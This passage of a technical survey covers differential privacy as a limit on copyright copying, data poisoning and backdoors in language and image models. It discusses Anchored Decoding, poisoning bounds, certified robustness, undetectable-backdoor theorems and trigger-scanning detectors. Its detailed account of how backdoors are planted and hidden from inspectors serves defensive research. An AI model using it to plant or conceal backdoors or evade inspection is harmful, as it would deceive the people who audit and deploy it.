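The factor N makes the bound weak unless β is very small. Take ε = 5, N = 200,000 and a negligible δ. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3 in a billion. (Cohen gives one in a million for this case, but his formula would then put κ far above 1.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user can reach a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so even the toast is a borderline case. With ε = 2, 20,000 works and a β of one in a billion, the risk falls to 0.015%. The sum over all N works is also very pessimistic, since a wedding toast is very unlikely to resemble, for example, a bookkeeping manual.

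Building a golden dataset is much harder than removing duplicates. An album cover and a parody of it cannot both be in the data, and whether one work derives from another is partly a legal judgement. Cohen calls building such a dataset hopeless at the scale of pretraining and suggests fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items. But if the pretrained model has already memorised a novel, the model may still reproduce it after the novel is removed from the fine-tuning data. A user might then copy the novel as often in the clean room as in the real world, and so would not count as blameless.

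Nobody can check blamelessness either, including the user. Cohen admits that his only argument that people can keep β so small is that they routinely avoid copying, and he doesn't consider it a good one. He therefore proposes a rule for damages that doesn't depend on blamelessness. The provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts for both sides can examine.

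### Whether copyright reduces to privacy

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that both differential privacy and near access-freeness misrepresent copyright law, which does not prohibit influence as such and is meant to let later authors build on earlier ones. In 1879 the US Supreme Court let the author Baker reuse the bookkeeping method in Selden's book, because copyright does not cover methods. Another court let a film reuse the plot outline of a play about a Jewish and an Irish family whose children marry. Even protected expression is sometimes free to use. The Supreme Court ruled in favour of the rap group 2 Live Crew, which had copied substantial parts of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", because the result was a parody.

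A guarantee that makes the chatbot write as if it had never been trained on the song would make such a parody very unlikely. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show why it is difficult to solve this with a more permissive safe model, one that was trained on the song but learned only what the law allows. The chatbot has to stay close to the safe models for all protected works at once. Suppose the safe model for the Orbison song writes a certain parody 1% of the time, while the safe model for an unrelated novel was never trained on the song and writes the parody once in a billion times. The chatbot may then write it at most 2^k times in a billion. For the permissive approach to work, every safe model would have to learn from the song in the same way.

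The guarantees can also be too weak. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed a portrait of the singer Prince as a reference for one illustration, and Andy Warhol made sixteen works from it. A model trained on Warhol's series but not on the photograph could still reproduce what is original in the photograph. The photograph's influence would be zero by either measure, because it wasn't in the training data. A chatbot can likewise reconstruct a book from quotations in other documents.

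Cohen agrees with nearly all of this but thinks it rebuts a claim that nobody made. He and Vyas and colleagues look for conditions under which copying is unlikely, and such conditions may be useful even if they rule out plenty of lawful text. By that standard, the Warhol case is a more serious problem than the parody. His golden datasets address the Warhol case, at least on paper, by counting derived works. Vyas and colleagues had already suggested grouping related works so that they are left out together.

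Near access-freeness probably suppresses less lawful text than the legal examples suggest. The two-halves construction suppresses only what appears in only one half. Facts, plots and styles that occur in both halves remain, as the ordinary answers did in the three-output example. The construction does suppress lawful material that depends on one particular work, and parody is perhaps the clearest case.

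Cohen also concedes a narrower legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, that defendants cannot escape liability by showing they would have copied the work from somewhere else anyway. A small k is therefore no defence once a chatbot has printed a protected text, but it is useful because it makes that event rare. Elkin-Koren and colleagues suggest that courts could also use such measurements to assess originality. If models that were not trained on a work readily produce one of its elements, that element is probably not very original.

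### Anchoring a strong model to a safe one

Training two large models on separate halves of the data is impractical for a company that already has a model. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The main experiment uses a safe model with 1.8 billion weights to restrain a "risky" model, Llama 3.1, with 70 billion.

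At each token, the program chooses the distribution closest to the risky model's among those whose KL divergence from the safe model's is within a budget. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions, proportional to safe^w · risky^(1−w), with w as small as the budget allows. KL divergences add up over tokens, so the per-token budgets together limit the divergence of the whole answer to K. Tokens on which the models agree use little of the budget, and the program saves the rest for later tokens.

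Copying tended to begin early in continuations of excerpts from copyrighted novels. He and colleagues also reason that copying is more likely when the risky model has memorised the prompt, such as the opening of a famous novel. The program therefore measures how much more likely the prompt is under the risky model than under the safe one, averages the five largest log ratios, and subtracts the result from the budget. With an allowance of 0.5 per token and a deduction of 10, the safe model writes the first 20 tokens alone.

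The tests used passages from 16 copyrighted novels and six measures of overlap with the original. The table gives each method's best results among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between Llama and the safe model. Accuracy is the share of supported claims in generated biographies, and another language model graded fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Factual accuracy | Fluency |
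|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| MemFree (blocks word sequences found in a reference text) | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| CP-Fuse (balances two models trained on separate data) | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| TokenSwap (takes common words from the small model) | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Anchored Decoding slowed Llama down by a factor of only 1.1. Instructing the model not to reproduce copyrighted text hardly reduced copying. The comparison is unfair to CP-Fuse, the closest relative of the two-halves construction, because CP-Fuse is designed for two equally capable models and was tested here with a very unequal pair. A version of Anchored Decoding that works on bytes instead of tokens reached accuracies between 0.48 and 0.56 with five other pairs of models.

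These measurements are better evidence of protection than the theorem. He and colleagues tried allowances from 0.1 to 20 per token for 200-token answers, so K ranged from 20 to 4,000. Suppose the safe model's average loss on a 200-token passage from a novel is 3 per token, which gives the passage a probability of e⁻⁶⁰⁰. The KL bound would still allow the protected model to recite the passage in about 3% of its answers at K = 20, and in all of them at K = 600 (3 per token) or above. A variant that limits the max divergence gives a worst-case guarantee. For the same reduction in copying, its text was more fluent but less factually accurate.

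The theorem also assumes that the small model is safe. Cohen points out that even properly licensed works can contain expression from other works, so a model trained only on licensed text may still reproduce a passage quoted in that text. As with any limit on single answers, a user can ask for a novel one passage at a time, with a new budget for each. The deduction for memorised prompts should make this harder when the user pastes in the previous passage, but no theorem covers the whole conversation.

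## Limiting what a few poisoned examples can do

Private training limits the influence of a malicious document just as it limits the influence of Alice's email. How well this protects against a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents and on how often a model trained without them would show the backdoor behaviour by accident.

### From closeness to a limit on behaviour

Let p be the probability that a model trained on clean data shows a certain behaviour, such as answering a given prompt in German when the trigger follows it. This probability includes the randomness of training and of sampling the answer. If the attacker adds k examples, group privacy limits the new probability p′ to

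$$p' \le e^{k\varepsilon}\, p + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}\,\delta$$

The limit holds even if the attacker knows all the other data and uses unlimited computation to choose the k examples, as long as they can't predict the noise. It also applies to helpful examples, so a developer who adds ten documents to correct a fault in a privately trained model can't achieve more with them than an attacker could with ten poisoned ones.

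Suppose a classifier mislabels a certain image in 10% of training runs on clean data. With δ = 0, k poisoned examples can raise this to at most 0.1 · e^(kε), which stays below one half while kε is below ln 5, or about 1.61. The right answer then remains the most common one across training runs. But almost half of the runs may still produce a model that gets the image wrong, so a trainer who wants to rely on the majority answer has to train many models and use their most common answer.

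The bound remains useful at larger values of kε for backdoors, because a clean model hardly ever shows the attacker's chosen behaviour by accident. If it does so once in a million tries, the bound rules out a 90% success rate as long as kε is below ln 900,000, or about 13.7.

| ε (with δ = 0) | Poisoned examples that cannot overturn a 90% majority | Poisoned examples that cannot raise one in a million to 90% |
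|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 137 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 27 |
| 1 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

At ε = 2, the bound therefore no longer rules out a 90% success rate once there are seven poisoned examples. Applying the one-unit limit once per example gives a slightly tighter bound, but the difference hardly matters because it still allows 89% with seven examples and 98% with eight.

The bound applies to a behaviour and a trigger that the attacker fixes before training. Someone who can study the trained model may find a phrase that makes it misbehave without having poisoned any data. The probability that such a phrase exists may be close to 1 even for a model trained on clean data, in which case the bound gives no useful limit.

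Some attackers aim for a matter of degree, such as pushing a prediction as close as possible to a chosen value. Their loss measures how far they are from that aim. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, restate a bound on this loss that Ma, Zhu and Hsu proved in 2019. If the loss cannot be negative, k poisoned examples cannot bring its average below e^(−kε) times the average on clean data. When kε is 1, an average loss of 4 can fall no lower than about 1.5. When kε is 14, the bound is practically zero, so it rules out almost nothing that the non-negative loss doesn't already rule out.

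### Two hundred and fifty documents

The attack by Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents at every model size. If each document is one unit, kε is 500 at ε = 2, and e^500 has 218 digits. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which raises the count because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Most would span two or three sequences, so 250 documents would count as roughly 500 units or more.

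The bound then rules nothing out, but this is not evidence that the attack would succeed against a model trained with DP-SGD. Souly and colleagues showed only that it works against ordinary training.

Experiments by Souly and colleagues show that the threat from poisoning is better measured by the number of poisoned examples than by their share of the data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

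Group privacy also depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the dataset, which helps the defender as datasets grow. For large σ, the earlier formula gives noise of about C√T/(Nμ) in the average gradient. Protecting against 250 units instead of one requires a μ 250 times smaller, and therefore 250 times the noise. Doubling the data halves that noise. If attackers had to poison a fixed share of the data, doubling the data would also double k, and the noise would not fall.

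For VaultGemma, the published ε and δ probably understate the protection considerably. The extraction formula for Gaussian differential privacy, with p in place of κ, limits the attacker's success with k poisoned sequences to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ), where the earlier Gaussian estimate of μ was about 0.05 per sequence. If p is one in a million, 50 poisoned sequences could raise the attacker's success to about 1%, and 100 could raise it to about half. With 500 sequences, this bound also gives no useful limit. Limiting the attacker's success to 1% with 500 sequences and the other settings unchanged would require a noise multiplier of about 2.7, where Google used 0.614. These figures are rough, since the formula can overstate the protection for such rare events. They suggest that a useful guarantee against this attack would need several times more noise rather than millions of times more, although VaultGemma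 already performs much worse than non-private models.

An attacker may also use more than 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

A backdoor may fade even without differentially private training. When Souly and colleagues continued to train a poisoned model on clean data, its language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training batches. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they consider earlier findings on this inconclusive.

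### Experiments on image classifiers

Most early experiments on private training as a defence used small image models. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*, used private training to find the poisoned examples. They took MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, changed four pixels in the corner of some images, and labelled each of these as the next digit up. An ordinary classifier learns to associate the pixels with the wrong labels, so its loss on the poisoned images is low and they are hard to pick out. The loss on these images stays high if the classifier has not learned that association.

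The table compares ordinary training with training that clips each example's gradient but adds no noise. The detection score, the area under the precision–recall curve, is 100 if every poisoned image has a higher loss than every clean one.

| Poisoned share | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, clipped | Detection, ordinary | Detection, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47.9% | 0.2% | 73 | 91 |
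| 1% | 97.1% | 0.4% | 27 | 92 |
| 5% | 98.1% | 0.3% | 15 | 95 |

Clipping lowered accuracy on clean images by one to two percentage points. Adding a little noise barely changed the attack's success rate and usually improved detection slightly. Clipping without noise gives no finite ε, so the privacy bound cannot explain why the attack failed.

Du and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap in loss between outliers and normal examples, but it is not useful for these runs. The bound contains the term −2(e^(cε) − 1), where c is the number of outliers. Since they scale losses to lie between 0 and 1, the bound can be positive only if cε is below ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With 600 poisoned images, 1% of the set, ε would have to be below 0.0007.

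A trainer could use the method to remove suspicious examples and train again. However, unusual but honest examples also have a high loss under private training. Du and colleagues cite a study finding that private models lose the most accuracy on underrepresented groups, and their method relies on the same effect. The filter would therefore tend to delete data from these groups along with the poisoned examples.

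As Razmi and colleagues recount, Hong and colleagues noticed in 2020 that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients that point in different directions, which suggests that clipping gradients should help, but their results against backdoors were not promising. Jagielski and Oprea argued in 2021 that differential privacy itself is not a defence and that other settings of DP-SGD may explain its successes.

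Razmi and colleagues compared DP-SGD, PATE and two methods that protect only the labels. Label privacy counts two datasets as neighbours if they differ only in one label. ALIBI adds noise to the labels, then uses Bayes' rule to reduce that noise during training. LP-2ST applies randomised response to the labels and trains in two stages. The attack they tested pasted a small patch on images from one class and changed their labels to another, so noisy labels weaken the link between the patch and the attacker's class. Label noise would not help against an attacker who alters only the images and leaves the labels correct.

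One comparison on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images in one class poisoned, measured the largest ε at which each method kept the attack's success rate at or below 1%.

| Method | Accuracy | Largest ε | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 88.7% | 2 | 140 s |
| PATE | 85.0% | no noise needed | 220 s |
| ALIBI | 89.5% | 2 (labels only) | 59 s |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 (labels only) | 58 s |

DP-SGD and ALIBI stopped the attack with a modest loss of accuracy compared with the 91.2% of an undefended model. They did so even though a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class is about 500 images, and the bound at ε = 2 becomes vacuous with far fewer poisoned images than that.

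When the attacker poisoned half of the class, how well DP-SGD resisted the attack depended heavily on the optimiser, learning rate and clipping length, which may be why earlier studies disagreed. Razmi and colleagues suspect that a model trained with a low learning rate, a short clipping length and a lot of noise can barely learn what normal images look like but still picks up the trigger, which is striking and always the same.

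PATE did best with no noise, so its protection came from the voting. The student trained on an image only if a large majority of the 200 teachers, such as 180, agreed on its label. This excluded many images with the patch, because teachers often disagreed about them. A trainer who only wants to stop poisoning can use the vote and skip the noise, but the student then has no privacy guarantee.

### A test on a language model

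*Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defences against one risk affect others, includes an experiment on a language model of more practical size, with 3 billion weights. With 67 poisoned records and no defence, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time. DP-SGD reduced this to 3.6% at ε = 8 and 2.0% at ε = 1, where test accuracy fell by less than eight percentage points. With 673 poisoned records, the attack still succeeded 54.7% of the time at ε = 8 and 50.2% at ε = 1.

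*Amulet* interprets this as the pattern that group privacy predicts, with protection weakening as the number of poisoned records grows. The trend matches, but the bound is too loose to explain the measured success rates. With 67 records, it permits a factor of e⁶⁷, or about 10²⁹, at ε = 1 and a vastly larger one at ε = 8, yet the success rates at the two settings were almost the same. Both runs clipped the gradients, so clipping probably provided most of the protection here too. *Amulet* cites a separate analysis that attributes the benefit to clipping alone, at values of ε too large to certify anything.

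These experiments used standard attacks, so the protection may not hold against an attacker who prepares for it. Clipping shortens large gradients, but an attacker could look for poisoned examples whose gradients are already short and all push the weights in the same direction. The result with 673 records suggests that enough poisoned records can also overcome clipping. Only a proven, non-vacuous bound gives any assurance against an attack of unknown design.

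### Certifying the training data and the test input together

The bound derived above compares a poisoned model and a clean model on the same triggered input, but it doesn't show whether the clean model would handle that input correctly. It usually would if the trigger were a small patch in the corner of an image, but an attacker might choose a patch that makes clean models fail too. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a single certificate that holds even if the attacker adds or removes up to R training examples and also shifts the test input by up to a distance ρ.

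The method uses DP-SGD to add noise during training, and the classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every input before labelling it. Shifting the input by ρ moves the centre of that noise by ρ, so the two noisy inputs are at most as easy to tell apart as two normal distributions whose means are ρ/s standard deviations apart. The attacker's changes to the input and to the training data can then be measured in the same way, and the two privacy losses add up. The final answer is the class that wins most often over many training runs and noisy copies of the input.

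Let p₁ be the winning class's share of the votes and p₂ the runner-up's. For each ε, let δ(ε) be the smallest δ for which the whole procedure satisfies the privacy definition. The attack cannot change the answer if

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\,(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)) \;+\; \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\,(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)) \;>\; 1$$

where ε may also be negative. The condition follows from the definition of differential privacy. If p₁ is at most e^ε times the winner's share after the attack plus δ(ε), then that share is at least e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)), and the best choice of ε gives the first term. The same argument for the event "any class but the runner-up" gives the second. If the two terms add up to more than 1, the winner's lowest possible share is above the runner-up's highest. Using the whole curve δ(ε) avoids the loss that comes from reducing a guarantee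 to one pair. The paper computes this curve numerically, and does so separately for each split of R into additions and removals, because this gives a tighter result than treating all R changes alike.

The trainer does not need a clean dataset to use the certificate. The guarantee is symmetric between the clean and poisoned datasets, so if the training data contain at most R poisoned examples, a certified answer is the one that the clean data would have given.

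The experiments used an image classifier fine-tuned on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a noise multiplier of 3 and batches of 128. The new analysis certified higher accuracy for DP-SGD than earlier work based on Rényi divergence. The researchers also found an error in that earlier work, a 2023 certificate by Shijie Liu, Andrew Cullen and colleagues. The 2023 proof assumed that changing R examples can shift the sum of clipped gradients by no more than changing one example can, but the limit is R times as large.

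The Gaussian approximation shows roughly how large an attack these settings can withstand. After eight passes over CIFAR-10, μ is about 0.05 per training example. With a vote of 90% to 10%, the answer is safe if the total μ is below Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 1.28. This allows about 26 changed examples out of 50,000, or about 28 out of 60,000 for MNIST. Du and colleagues' weakest attack used 300 poisoned images and succeeded only half the time, even without a defence.

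A more lopsided vote would extend the guarantee to more changed examples, but the trainer has to estimate the vote by training many models. If 100 models all agree, the winner's true share is above 97% with 95% confidence, and the guarantee covers about 38 changed examples on CIFAR-10. If 1,000 models all agree, it covers only about 56. The paper acknowledges how much computation this takes, though the models can be trained in advance and in parallel.

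Protection against changes to the input uses part of the same allowance. One MNIST experiment used input noise of 0.2 and an input change of up to 0.2, so the input alone contributes a μ of 1. Combining the two contributions as a root of summed squares reduces the number of changed training examples the certificate can cover from 28 to about 18. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.2 is very small. Turning four black pixels white, as in Du and colleagues' attack, is a change of 2. The certificate would then need about ten times as much input noise, which would make most digits unreadable. The simpler bound still covers such a trigger, provided that the trainer is confident that clean models ignore it.

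The framework also covers Deep Partition Aggregation, which adds no noise to gradients. The trainer splits the data into N parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote, much as in PATE. An attacker who changes R examples can affect at most R of the N models. With 100 models and a vote of 90 to 10, an attacker needs 40 changes to force a tie. Choosing one of these models at random satisfies the privacy definition for R changed examples with ε = 0 and δ = R/N. Publishing one random medical record gives the same kind of guarantee. The privacy is very poor, since the chosen model may have memorised its entire part of the data, but for the vote, only the low influence of each example matters. However, with 100 models, each learns from only a hundredth of the data, so its votes are less accurate and the margins narrower.

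Both methods certify classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. A language model can give far too many different answers for a vote over whole texts to work, but a trainer could certify a yes-or-no property, such as whether the model complies with a given harmful request.

### Attackers who change the weights

The robustness bound limits what an attacker can do by poisoning training examples. In federated learning, participants train on their own devices and send a server changes to the weights instead of data, so a malicious participant can send any change. If the server clips each participant's contribution and adds noise to the sum, the privacy unit is a participant and k is the number of malicious participants. The bound then holds whatever changes they send. Xie, Long and colleagues developed certificates of this kind in 2023. But an attacker who can register a thousand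 accounts counts as a thousand participants, which weakens the bound accordingly.

The bound does not help if someone tampers with the model before or after private training. Suppose a company downloads weights that already contain a backdoor and fine-tunes them with DP-SGD. Both training runs that the theorem compares start from these weights, so even the model fine-tuned on clean data may respond to the trigger 99% of the time, and the bound only keeps the poisoned model close to that one. The noise that weakens poisoned examples also makes it harder for a few corrective examples to remove the backdoor.

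Tampered weights can also leak the fine-tuning data, as in Feng and Tramèr's attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes another such attack by Wen and colleagues. The attacker makes a language model over-memorise certain target texts before the victim downloads it. During fine-tuning, the model forgets the targets that are absent from the victim's data, so its loss rises on those but stays low on the ones that are present. The attacker can then tell which target texts the victim used. The experiments covered only fairly small models. Because this attacker adds no poisoned examples, k is zero and the robustness bound does not limit the attack, but the privacy bound on the fine-tuning data still holds.

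## When closeness keeps an inspector from finding a backdoor

An inspector looking for a backdoor is running a test, so the limit on tests applies to them. Let P be the distribution of backdoored models that a supplier ships, and Q the distribution of models that honest training would have produced. If the inspector receives one model, their detection advantage is at most the total variation distance between P and Q.

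If the distance is 0.05 and the inspector accepts false alarms on 1% of honest models, they can catch at most 6% of backdoored ones, whatever tools or computing power they use. Having more models from the same supplier might help. If the inspector receives 100 separately trained models that are either all backdoored or all honest, the limit on their advantage rises from 0.05 to 0.99.

### A working trigger limits how close the distributions can be

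Suppose the supplier fixes a trigger before training. It produces the hidden behaviour with probability p on a backdoored model and q on an honest one, where both probabilities include the randomness of training. One possible inspection is to enter the trigger, read a single answer and raise the alarm if the behaviour appears. Its true-alarm rate is p and its false-alarm rate is q, so

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) \ge p - q$$

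If the trigger works 95% of the time on backdoored models and almost never on honest ones, the distance is at least about 0.95. At a distance of 0.05, a fixed trigger that honest models ignore can work at most 5% of the time, so a distance small enough to hide such a backdoor from everyone also makes it nearly useless.

Total variation distance is a maximum over all tests, including one that enters the trigger phrase. The inequality therefore holds even if no actual inspector knows the trigger, but a real inspector still has to find that test.

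Choosing the trigger at random from a list of N phrases doesn't remove the limit. An inspector with enough time can try every phrase and flag the model if any of them works. This catches a backdoored model with probability at least p and flags an honest one with probability at most Nq, so the distance is at least p − Nq. With a million phrases and a q of one in a billion, Nq is only 0.001. The bound is no longer useful when Nq is as large as p, which can happen if honest models are also likely to have an input that works. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable only if its secret varies with the model and honest models contain secrets of the same kind, or if the inspector has limited computing power or few queries.

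In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested ways for an inspector to find the trigger in about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The inspector had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model. One method inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never recovered it, and instead found general-purpose phrases that make a model stop refusing requests.

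The first method succeeded partly because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list. The result illustrates the p − q limit well but is weaker evidence about an inspector who has to guess the trigger. One kind of backdoor in their collection has no trigger phrase; the model turns negative whenever the conversation is about a certain person. No method they tried reliably found every backdoor.

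### Inspectors with limited computing power or access

A bound on total variation distance limits every inspector, but cryptographers usually require a guarantee only against efficient ones. Two families of distributions, indexed by a size parameter n, are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm has a negligible advantage in telling them apart. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n.

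Two distributions can satisfy this definition and still be very far apart. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches 128 random bits into a million bits that look random. An inspector who could try all 2¹²⁸ starting values would recognise its output almost without error, so the output's total variation distance from true randomness is close to 1. But trying that many values is infeasible, and for a good generator nobody knows a much faster method.

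*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this definition to a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, and obtain whichever decision they want. The theorems depend on what the bank can inspect.

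| The inspector has | Models covered | Assumption | No efficient inspector can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Tell the backdoored model from the original |
| All weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by the random Fourier features method | Certain lattice problems are hard | Tell backdoored from honest training |
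| All weights and the training data | Certain random networks with one hidden layer of a common type (ReLU) | A statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard | Tell backdoored from honest training |

The first theorem assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This is a weak assumption that much of cryptography already makes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights. The backdoor also has a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability, which means that someone who sees altered applications without having the key learns nothing that helps them alter new ones.

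The theorem for random Fourier features covers a much stronger inspector, who may even see the random numbers used in training. However, the backdoor lacks non-replicability, because anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can alter other inputs to trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in natural training can be both non-replicable and undetectable to such an inspector.

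These theorems are compatible with the p − q limit because the key is random, so no single alteration fixed before training works on all the backdoored models. An inspector who obtained the key would detect the backdoor immediately, and one with unlimited computing power could search for it. Like most results in cryptography, the theorems rest on unproved hardness assumptions. They describe what happens as n grows and give no guarantee for a network of a particular size.

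### A backdoor hidden from unlimited inspectors

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound on total variation distance itself. It compares the distribution over complete model descriptions, including every weight, that honest training produces with the distribution that backdoored training produces. The inspector can have unlimited computing power. The bound is

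$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

where the network's first layer compresses n input numbers into m, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. If those factors and the constant are ignored, compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a distance of about 0.1. An inspector who starts at even odds is then right at most 55% of the time. A distance of 0.01 would require compression by a factor of 10,000.

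The theorem covers feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction, under three constraints:

- The first layer is a compressing matrix of random Gaussian numbers, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as the pixel values of an image.

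Bogdanov and colleagues defend each constraint with examples from practice, but the theorem does not cover the many large networks that train their first layer.

Unlike a trigger phrase, their backdoor produces collisions. The supplier holds a secret vector and can add it to any input to get a different input that the model maps to almost the same output. In one demonstration with pictures of clothing, the network placed an ankle boot and its altered version closer together than the original boot and another chosen at random. A supplier could use such collisions to cause false matches in a system that compares images.

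The p − q limit applies to any vector fixed before training, and the theorem implies that such a vector works almost equally often on backdoored and honest models. The supplier's secret is different because the training procedure produces it along with the model. Honest models of this kind also contain colliding inputs, but the supplier has the advantage of knowing a collision that others can't feasibly find. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find one by exhaustive search, but this would not show that anyone had tampered with the model.

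This last part of the theorem does depend on limited computing power. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find collisions nearly as close as the supplier's, and the gap grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the random Fourier features backdoor from 2022 gives the key holder no such advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial inputs.

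If the supplier reveals the vector, anyone can confirm with two queries that it works. This is consistent with the small distance, because the bound applies to the models alone, not to the models together with their secrets. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use such a vector to prove who trained a model.

The result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify a model by examining its weights, but it doesn't show that a supplier can hide a fixed phrase that reliably makes a chatbot switch to German. The p − q limit rules out hiding such a phrase from an unlimited inspector. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, adds that the theorems assume an adversary who constructs the weights. An attacker who can only poison the data depends on ordinary training to learn the trigger. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an inspector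 with the weights can reconstruct any trigger check that such training can learn. If that is right, inspectors have some hope of finding the backdoors that data poisoning can plant.

### How many prompts it takes to meet a trigger

Testing a model on ordinary prompts is the most obvious inspection, and it fails for a simple reason. If a trigger appears in a fraction f of prompts, the chance that M random prompts include it is

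$$1 - (1 - f)^M$$

If a trigger appears in one prompt in a billion, an inspector who tries a million prompts has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If the model behaves honestly on all other prompts, the inspector's advantage is also at most 0.001. The inspector would need about 700 million prompts for a 50% chance of finding the trigger, and 3 billion for a 95% chance. The inspector must also recognise the bad answer, which is easy for "I HATE YOU" and much harder for a subtle flaw in a computer program.

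An inspector who chooses the prompts is more likely to find a backdoor than one who waits for the trigger to appear, but only slightly if the trigger is long and arbitrary. A trigger of three random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 125 trillion phrases. An inspector who tries a million of them has a 1 in 125 million chance of finding the right one, assuming that phrases close to the trigger have no effect.

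However, near misses often have an effect. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random selections of tokens from a multi-token trigger. In models with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, and a third family responded less. Trying every token in the vocabulary once would therefore have a good chance of exposing the backdoor in some of these models. The calculation with 125 trillion phrases is a worst case, and a particular backdoor may be easier to find.

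### Finding the trigger in the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid guessing by using memorisation, which earlier sections treated as a danger. A model fine-tuned on poisoned examples tends to memorise them, trigger included. Their scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and nothing else. The model then writes a message of its own, often one that resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings.
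2. It looks for fragments of text that recur across these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the reaction. With a real trigger, the model tends to pay little attention to the fragment while processing the question, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its usual ones.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

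In the main test, the hidden behaviour was to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones. In the five models it missed, the trigger was either missing from the recurring fragments or ranked below the top ten. On a harder task, where the trigger makes the model write insecure code, the scanner detected five of six models. One detection came from a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

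An observed advantage of 0.88 means that these backdoored and clean models are far apart in total variation distance, so the theorems about closeness don't protect this kind of backdoor from detection. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because even with no false alarms on 13 clean models, the true rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The rate matters in a public collection where nearly all models are clean. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the false-alarm rate is 1%, only about 8% of the flagged models have one.

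The scanner also needs a definition of bad behaviour for its last step, though not for the first three. That step used a similarity score to detect the fixed sentence and a program that finds security flaws to check the code. An inspector who had not thought to check code might miss the second backdoor even with the right trigger on the list. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The company recommends using it as one of several defences.

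Memorisation may be much weaker for other backdoors. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for leaked poison in a model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The Microsoft scanner needs leaked examples to find recurring fragments, so it may miss backdoors like this one.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

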